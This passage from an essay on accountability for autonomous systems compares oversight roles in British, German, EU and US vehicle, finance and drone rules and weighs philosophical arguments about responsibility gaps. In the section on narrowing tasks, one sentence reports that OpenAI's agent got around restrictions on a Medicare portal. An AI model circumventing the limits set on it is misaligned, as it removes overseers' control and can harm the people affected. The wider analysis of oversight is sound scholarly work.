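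The self-driving entity is responsible for whether the technology can drive safely. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* gives the examples of a delivery van that sets off with mud on one of its sensors and a lorry that stops at night because it meets a situation it can't resolve. The operator is mainly responsible for checking the van's sensor and deciding what the lorry does next.

The operator may employ assistants to help its vehicles from a control room, and it would remain responsible even if it hired another company to do this work. The Department for Transport thinks the assistants' advice, such as identifying an object in the road, should not be safety-critical, and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. A slow answer should then delay the vehicle without causing a death. The department has also asked how many vehicles one assistant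 should support and whether the law should regulate assistants' working hours.

One provision of the Act lets the government require a company to nominate someone to be responsible for the safety information it gives the government. The company can't nominate her without her consent. If the company commits an offence by giving false safety information or withholding required information, the nominee commits the offence too, with a maximum sentence of five years. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, but the court ignores that defence when it considers her case. She has to prove that she herself took all reasonable precautions to prevent the offence.

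This is the closest any of these laws comes to having a person accept responsibility in advance. But the nominee consents to answer only for information, and she has a defence if she was careful. A nominee who can't see the company's test results should refuse the role, since she would struggle to prove that she took precautions over data she never saw. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the company's offence or connived at it.

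### Germany's technical supervisor

A 2021 German law allows driverless vehicles to operate in areas the authorities have approved in advance. It amended the Road Traffic Act, took effect that July and, unlike the British and European rules, is fully in force. Every vehicle needs a technical supervisor, who must be a person, not a company. The supervisor can work from a control room and doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly.

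The vehicle's keeper, typically the company that runs it, must make sure that somebody does the job. The supervisor has four main duties:

1. When the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre it can't carry out on its own authority, she assesses it and decides whether to approve it.
2. If the vehicle signals that she should switch off the self-driving function, she does so without delay.
3. She evaluates the vehicle's reports about its own condition and takes any safety measures they call for.
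4. If the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop, she contacts the passengers and does what is necessary for road safety.

The first duty is particularly well drafted because it arises only once the vehicle has shown her the proposed manoeuvre and the data allow her to judge the situation, and only if approving it would not endanger traffic. A supervisor whose screen shows a frozen picture therefore has no duty to approve anything. The vehicle must also check the manoeuvre she chooses and stop safely if carrying it out would put people at risk, so a mistake by her need not cause a crash.

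The German supervisor must meet unusually demanding requirements. A 2022 regulation required a degree or state-certified technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, as well as training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for the relevant class of vehicle. Britain's user-in-charge needs only the licence, which makes sense because she may have to drive, whereas the German supervisor has to interpret a fault report from a vehicle she can't see. However, an engineering degree is a poor test of whether someone can stay alert through a night shift, and it doesn't show how many vehicles she can supervise at once.

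In Germany, the keeper of a self-driving vehicle is strictly liable for injuries it causes, up to €10 million, twice the ordinary limit. Victims can therefore claim compensation without having to blame the employee supervising the vehicle. The supervisor does not count as the driver and is liable only if she was at fault, and the keeper must insure her against that liability. She could still be charged with negligent homicide if she ignored a warning and someone died.

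### Two seconds

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 70 miles per hour on a British motorway when it detects a fault and signals to the woman in the driving seat to take over. Two seconds and about 63 metres later, she has looked up from a film but hasn't touched the wheel, and the car swerves and kills a motorcyclist.

If Britain adopts the ten-second minimum, she has eight seconds left and commits no driving offence. The car is at fault because it should have kept driving safely throughout the period. The government can suspend its authorisation, and the insurer compensates the motorcyclist's family and can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. But perhaps nobody will be convicted of causing the death. The self-driving entity commits a serious crime if it concealed the fault from the government, but the death alone does not make it guilty of one. The Act therefore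 accepts that such deaths may go unpunished and relies on compensation and regulation instead.

The woman must still prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended, which she can hardly do from memory. Britain's Law Commissions recommended that the car record when it issues a demand, but the Department for Transport's list of what new UN guidelines will probably require doesn't include this. The department says that Britain may need to add requirements of its own. If the company's software doesn't record the time of the demand, an innocent person could lose her immunity.

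If she had grabbed the wheel after one second and the car hit the motorcyclist anyway, she would no longer have been the user-in-charge. The Act would still protect her if the death resulted from something the car did before she took over and her driving met the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances, which include having had one second to work out what was happening.

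If the crash came nine seconds after the demand, the Act would still protect her even if she had seen the motorcyclist in plenty of time, knew how to brake, and kept watching him out of curiosity. She would meet all the conditions for moral responsibility and deserve blame. A fixed period lets people know when their duty begins, but it can excuse someone who could easily have saved a life.

Suppose a driverless shuttle in Germany asks its technical supervisor to approve a manoeuvre around a parked van, but two seconds later pulls out without her approval and hits a cyclist. She has not had time to judge the situation, so she has breached no duty. The keeper must compensate the cyclist without proof of fault, and can claim against the manufacturer because the shuttle should have waited or stopped safely. If the supervisor had dismissed three warnings about the same problem that morning, she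 might be at fault, and so might the keeper.

An earlier German law, from 2017, covers cars with a person in the driving seat. She may look away from the road but is still the driver, and must take over without delay when the car alerts her or when the need is obvious. If she had only two seconds to react, she would probably be excused for failing to take over. But a civil court would presume she was at fault until she showed otherwise, whereas under the British scheme the victim claims from the insurer.

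### Senior managers in finance

British financial regulation makes named individuals responsible without mentioning AI. Its senior managers regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms. A firm chooses a candidate for a senior role, and the regulator must approve her as fit and proper. A written statement lists what she is responsible for. Unlike the claims handler who signed for a system she had hardly seen, she therefore knows the scope of her responsibility before she accepts it.

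The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two main regulators, can take action against a senior manager if it shows that:

1. Her firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. She was responsible at the time for managing the activity in question.
3. She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Parliament originally intended to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof on the regulator. Under its guidance, the FCA considers what a competent manager in the same position would have done at the time, without hindsight. A manager, like a military commander, can be at fault without knowing about the breach. But she has a stronger defence than a company president under the *Park* doctrine, who escapes liability only if he was powerless to prevent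 the violation.

The case of Carlos Abarca shows what reasonable steps can mean for technology. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018. After the move, many customers couldn't use their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial safety, fined him £81,620. He had not done enough to make sure that the bank supervised its main technology supplier, and had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without properly checking them. He needed to ask what those assurances were based on, but he didn't need to find the software's faults himself.

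The same standard would apply to a manager whose bank uses an AI system to refuse loans. If the provider claims the system is accurate, she should ask how the provider tested it and whether the tests covered customers like hers. If complaints rise after the bank starts using the system, she should have somebody investigate. Another rule requires managers to delegate only to an "appropriate person" and to oversee how that person does the work. An AI system isn't a person, so she can't satisfy this rule by delegating to it. She needs to put a suitable employee in charge of it.

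The regulators haven't created a separate senior role for AI, and responsibility for technology normally belongs to the head of operations. The PRA also expects banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital to make a senior manager responsible for the risks from models, including AI. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee found this framework too vague and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance a senior manager must have about an AI system to have acted reasonably. The committee was right to ask for this, because the word "reasonable" gives a manager little help when nobody, including the provider, can fully explain how a system reaches its decisions.

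### Drone pilots and supervisors

American rules for small drones make a remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and give her the final say over it. She must pass a test to get a certificate. She must also check the drone before take-off and be able to direct it away from danger. Normally she or an observer has to keep it in sight. The rules give her no general immunity if the software fails, but she can defend herself by showing that she did what they required.

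Holding a pilot responsible for each flight works badly for a company with hundreds of automated delivery drones. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules for flights beyond the operator's sight that would replace the pilot with an operations supervisor. The supervisor would be responsible for the company's drone operations as a whole, while flight coordinators would monitor particular flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, but the company would have to train them. The FAA was still taking comments on parts of the proposal in early 2026, and the proposal will not be binding until the agency issues a final rule.

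The proposed supervisor resembles a senior manager more than a pilot. If a drone falls on a house, investigators would ask whether she had trained the coordinators and acted on earlier faults, not whether she could have steered it away. That is fairer to her if she has the authority to ground the fleet. Otherwise, she would be responsible for more than the pilot is, with less power to prevent the crash.

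| Who is named | How she enters the role | Capacities required | What she must do | What protects her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU overseer (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The deployer assigns her | Competence, training, authority and support | Monitor the system, and disregard or stop it when necessary | The Act's duties fall on the provider and deployer, but she has no immunity |
| British user-in-charge (not yet in operation) | She sits in the driving seat while the feature is on | A licence, and being awake and fit to drive | Take over when the car demands it | Immunity for how the car drives until the transition period ends |
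| British nominee for safety information (not yet in operation) | The company nominates her with her consent | None stated in the Act | Take precautions against false or missing information | A defence if she proves that she was careful |
| German technical supervisor (in force) | The vehicle's keeper appoints her | A technical qualification, manufacturer's training and a licence | Assess manoeuvres, switch the function off and respond to faults | She pays only for her own fault, and the keeper insures her |
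| British senior manager (in force) | She accepts the post and the regulator approves her | Fitness for the role | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | The regulator must prove that she didn't |
| US remote pilot (in force) | She takes command of the flight | A certificate and the ability to direct the drone | Check the drone and fly it safely | No general immunity, but she can show that she followed the rules |
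| US operations supervisor (2025 proposal) | The company appoints her | Company training, but no pilot's certificate | Manage the company's operations safely | Coordinators handle particular flights, but the proposal gives her no general immunity |

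## Whether a system may be deployed

Laws that create an oversight role rest on the assumption that somebody suitable can fill it. If nobody can, the organisation that wants to use the system must decide whether to use it at all.

### The argument from missing responsibility

The argument for leaving such a system switched off has three premises:

1. People may impose a serious risk on others only if someone can answer for the harm that results.
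2. An oversight role supplies such a person only if she meets the capacity conditions, which means having enough power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the harm.
3. For some systems in some settings, nobody meets those conditions.

It follows that nobody may deploy those systems in those settings.

Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons is the best-known version of the argument that a system should not be deployed unless someone can be held responsible for the harm it causes. Sparrow has in mind someone a court could punish. Champagne and Tonkens would allow a machine to be used only if someone first volunteers to take the blame for it.

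Baum and colleagues place fewer requirements on the responsible person and more on the machine. They doubt that present agents can support anticipatory oversight, so they consider high-risk deployments morally impermissible until engineers solve the problem. They leave open whether such deployments would also break the EU AI Act, which requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. Their position differs from Sparrow's because better technology could remove the restriction without making the machine a person. It also differs from Champagne and Tonkens's because a volunteer's agreement to accept responsibility would not make an agent easier to oversee.

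Those who want to forbid a system on these grounds arguably have to defend all three premises. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* places the burden of proof on advocates of a ban for every objection except doubts about whether the weapons can comply with the laws of war.

### Twenty injuries instead of a hundred

Suppose, using invented figures, that a town's minibuses injure 100 people per million trips, always through a driver's mistake, so each victim has somebody to question. A driverless service would injure only 20, but nobody could answer for those injuries. If the town runs ten million trips a year and insists on human drivers, it accepts 1,000 injuries a year instead of 200. It would be hard to justify this to the 800 additional victims on the grounds that a driver is responsible for each injury.

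Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons on related grounds. They deny that a weapon's near-autonomy leaves the gap Sparrow describes. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is responsible for the crash, and a warlord who arms children is responsible for their killings. But they accept a narrower "blameworthiness gap", in which nobody is to blame for a death. Suppose engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, killing people. The engineers are not to blame, because the money needed for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. A robot could likewise be as reliable as morality requires and still kill a civilian. Its maker might owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect, without deserving blame.

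The robot must be reliable enough to reduce the risk to the people it endangers, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Simpson and Müller follow the philosopher James Lenman in holding that precautions must aim at the safety of each person affected, so lowering the total risk is not enough. Two driverless systems with the same total risk can therefore differ morally.

| Injuries per million trips | Passengers | Pedestrians | Total |
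|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| System A | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| System B | 5 | 15 | 20 |

System B fails because it makes passengers safer while raising the risk to pedestrians by half. System A passes if its maker can't make it any safer. If a better sensor would reduce pedestrian injuries from eight to three, the maker has to fit it. The result also depends on how finely the town breaks down its figures, since System A might be safer for pedestrians overall but worse at recognising people in wheelchairs.

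Simpson and Müller compare the risk that civilians in a war face from an army with robots to the risk they would face from an all-human army. They liken deploying the robots to building a dam above a village that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers benefit if they are less likely to drown than before. Scientists disagree about whether robots would endanger fewer civilians. The comparison also assumes that the army would fight with or without robots. If robots made a government more willing to go to war, civilians could be in more danger overall even if each operation was safer.

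*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2022) also counts the benefit to soldiers. If autonomous weapons reliably followed the laws of war, fewer young people would have to make decisions that leave them traumatised or guilty of a wrong. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't compensate civilians who are harmed.

Simpson and Müller make a good case that a gap in blame is not enough reason to reject a large reduction in harm. They don't show that victims should go without an explanation or compensation, and the minibus example makes the choice look starker than it usually is. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that a gap is most plausible when people deploy a weapon without knowing that it could commit a war crime. A company that has measured 20 injuries per million trips knows that it will hurt people, so it can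 keep records, arrange investigations and set money aside before it starts. These arrangements are a much smaller burden than 80 extra injuries per million trips. The need for someone to answer for harm is therefore usually a reason to deploy the system with these arrangements, and only rarely a reason to keep the more dangerous minibuses.

### Tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, moral obligations conflict and every option leaves one unmet, as when two patients need the only ventilator. Some people convince themselves that there is no real conflict. Others take responsibility for the choice, which can develop their moral character but may leave them with undeserved guilt or blame. People can also hand the choice to somebody else, who then bears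 the distress. Present-day machines feel no distress, so Danaher thinks delegating to them can spare everyone this burden, provided people accept that nobody is responsible for how the machines choose.

He limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take account of the competing moral claims. He also thinks people should keep making enough hard decisions themselves to stay practised in moral judgement.

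The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. On his view, hospital managers who have a machine divide the budget are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the outcome is painful, as when two parties send a dispute to an arbitrator. He adds that people often shouldn't bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place.

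This argument is persuasive about blame. But the family of the patient who didn't get the ventilator can still reasonably ask how the system ranked him and why the hospital relied on it. Arbitrators usually give reasons for their decisions. Danaher recognises that a company might call an ordinary choice tragic to escape responsibility, and he wants open deliberation before anyone delegates such a choice. The hospital could draw on that deliberation to answer the family.

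Danaher's argument is about moral dilemmas, so it also covers few of the 20 injuries in the minibus example. If a driverless bus hits a pedestrian because its software misclassified her as a shadow, no dilemma was involved. Tolerating a responsibility gap in such cases has to be justified by the reduction in harm.

### Who else could answer

An organisation may be able to answer for a system even when none of its members could do so alone, whereas the argument against deployment assumes that if no overseer can answer for it, nobody can. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the captain couldn't see them from the bridge, and managers ashore had dismissed requests for a warning light. The official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout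 the company. A manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed in 1990 because English law then required proof that a senior individual was guilty of the crime. Since 2008, British courts have been able to convict an organisation if the way its senior managers ran it was a substantial part of a gross failure of care.

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the ferry case to argue that a company can be responsible in its own right, because it can form judgements about its options and act on them. A company also keeps records, has money and remains after the employee on duty has resigned. If a driverless bus injures someone, the company can tell the injured person what its engineers knew, what its controllers saw and why its directors approved the route, even if no employee knows all of this. Someone has to speak for the company, but that person doesn't have to take the blame for what it did.

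The ferry company was at fault at every level, so the case doesn't show that a company can be to blame when everyone in it was careful. A careful company can still give an explanation. A greater difficulty is that companies close, and a victim can't question one that no longer exists. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to file their safety records with an independent body.

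Compensation doesn't require an answerable person either. Danaher suggests social insurance funds that would pay victims without making any individual liable. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, he focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability, but New Zealand has had a working scheme of this kind since 1974. It compensates people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation.

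Suppose the 20 people injured per million trips need $50,000 each on average. A fund would have to pay out $1 million, so it could charge bus companies a levy of $1 per trip. A flat levy would give a careless company no financial reason to improve, but if the levy depended on each company's injury rate, one that injured 40 people per million trips would pay $2 per trip and could save money by improving. The fund could also refuse to cover companies that didn't hand over their records after an accident, since paying compensation doesn't show why the accident happened.

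If the company can explain an injury and a fund pays for it, the victim gets most of what he is owed. The bus company therefore doesn't need an ideal overseer just to have someone answer for injuries. It may still need one for safety, because neither an apology nor a fund can prevent a collision. If the figure of 20 injuries came from trials with attentive, well-rested controllers, the company can't rely on it when one tired controller is watching thirty buses.

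### A narrower task

Whether anyone can oversee a system depends partly on where it operates. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes a similar point about the reliability of rifles, which jam less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp, and less often in a swamp than in a sandy desert. A deployer who finds that nobody can oversee a system may therefore be able to make oversight possible by changing the setting or the task.

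A controller who couldn't supervise buses driving across a town at 30 miles per hour might be able to supervise them on a fixed route around a hospital at 10 miles per hour. If she takes three seconds to understand an alarm, a bus travels about 40 metres in that time at the higher speed, but only about 13 at the lower. The pharmacy chain can likewise send its pharmacist fewer prescription changes to approve, and a principal can narrow what her AI agent is allowed to do.

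Clear limits also make it easier to tell who was at fault. Simpson and Müller point out that someone who drives a seven-tonne lorry across a bridge marked for vehicles of up to five tonnes is responsible if the bridge collapses. Similarly, a commander who uses a robot outside its approved conditions is to blame for the killings that follow.

Narrowing the task has limits. Somebody has to enforce the boundary, and enforcement can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agent got around the restrictions on the Medicare portal. Narrowing the task may also lose most of the benefit, since buses that circle a hospital prevent few of the injuries that minibuses cause elsewhere in town. Some tasks remain hard to oversee however small they are. Recognising surrender may be as hard for a weapon in one valley as in a whole country, and a controller may not have time to correct it. The argument against deployment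 is most convincing in cases like this, especially if the weapon doesn't reduce the risk to the people it might kill.

### Decisions that should stay with people

Apart from concerns about harm, Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, thinks judges and doctors should be reluctant to hand over some decisions to an AI system, even if it always reached the same conclusion as human experts. A defendant who faces life in prison deserves a decision from someone who understands what the sentence will do to her life and takes responsibility for imposing it. Susienka calls this "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed as moral agents. A machine can't give this respect because it isn't a moral agent and doesn't share human vulnerability, and neither can a judge who merely reads out the machine's sentence.

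Susienka also worries about how automated sentencing would affect judges and citizens. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her may begin to doubt that the law is just. If machines do the sentencing, judges lose this opportunity to question the law, and citizens may come to feel less responsible for the laws they live under.

Susienka doubts that requiring a judge to approve each machine-written sentence would be an adequate compromise, and cites Karen Yeung's warning that people who supervise such systems may be reluctant to intervene and may end up in a moral crumple zone.

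Defendants also have an interest in a fair sentence. If judges gave excessive sentences to 100 defendants in a thousand and a machine gave them to only 20, keeping the judges would mean that 80 more people lost months or years of their lives. Susienka's case is clearest when the machine is only as accurate as the judge, and she concedes that trade-offs may sometimes justify using AI. Human judges don't always offer much recognition either, particularly when they have thirty people to sentence in one morning. Susienka also objects that a machine's sentence is based on statistics about people similar to the defendant, but experienced judges too rely on what happened with similar defendants. Danaher might add that machines could relieve judges of some of the burden Susienka wants them to bear.

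Susienka's argument seems stronger for sentencing than for medical diagnosis. A sentence condemns someone on behalf of a community, so it matters who pronounces it. A patient mainly wants her diagnosis to be correct, and her doctor can still show that he takes her situation seriously when they discuss treatment.

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and thinks the public should deliberate about which ones. She wouldn't necessarily stop a defendant from choosing an AI judge, which he might prefer if the courts had a history of bias against people like him. This seems right, since the recognition is owed to him, so he can give it up but a court can't do it for him to save money. But the choice has to be free, and a defendant in custody who can be sentenced by a machine tomorrow or by a judge in eight months is under a good deal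 of pressure to accept the machine.

### What the deployer can choose

If the bus company concludes that it may deploy System A, it still has to decide who does what. Depending on how it assigns these roles, the same bus service can treat its staff fairly or leave them in a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for failures they had little control over.

The company can have one person intervene and another answer for the system. A controller watches the buses and presses the stop button, while a director explains any injuries and the company pays for them. Porter attributes the harm to those who delegated the task, and Pettit holds that companies can be responsible, so both views support this arrangement. Faas and colleagues found that overseers with only one option performed better but felt less responsible. With this arrangement, the company can give the controller the safest controls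 without worrying about how responsible she feels, because the director answers for the system. The controller still answers for her own carelessness, such as watching television on duty.

The role should also go to someone with the power to stop the system. If only the head of operations can ground the fleet, it is pointless to make the controller responsible for a software fault that affects every bus. Sterz and colleagues' condition of causal power supports this, as does the defence of powerlessness in *Park*. But the head of operations may be asleep when the reports arrive, so it might be better to let the controller, who has the information, ground the fleet for an hour on her own authority. If only the provider can correct the software, it has to answer for failing to do so. On Baum and colleagues' view, that doesn't reduce what the bus company owes.

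The company also chooses the controller's workload, which it can calculate before the service starts. If each bus raises two alarms an hour and each alarm takes five minutes to handle, each bus takes ten minutes of her time per hour. Six buses would fill the hour, even if no two alarms came at once. Four would leave her 20 minutes to rest or deal with something unexpected. Baum and colleagues' demand that overseers have enough time supports limiting the number of buses per controller. Simpson and Müller's requirement that the risk be as low as feasible also supports a limit if more controllers would mean fewer injuries.

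Finally, the company can let people refuse the role without losing their jobs. Champagne and Tonkens's view supports this most directly, because it requires prior consent. The company can also learn from refusals. If three trained controllers turn the job down, it should find out why before asking a fourth.

Champagne and Tonkens would keep the buses off the road until somebody agreed to take on the duty to answer for harm. Simpson and Müller's reasoning gives the company a reason to look for another solution, because every trip moved back to a minibus is five times as likely to injure someone. The company could run fewer buses, improve the controls or have a director take on that duty. But if the controllers refused it because they had seen the buses fail to detect people in wheelchairs, the company could no longer assume that System A made everyone safer, and it should keep the buses in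 the depot until it had checked.
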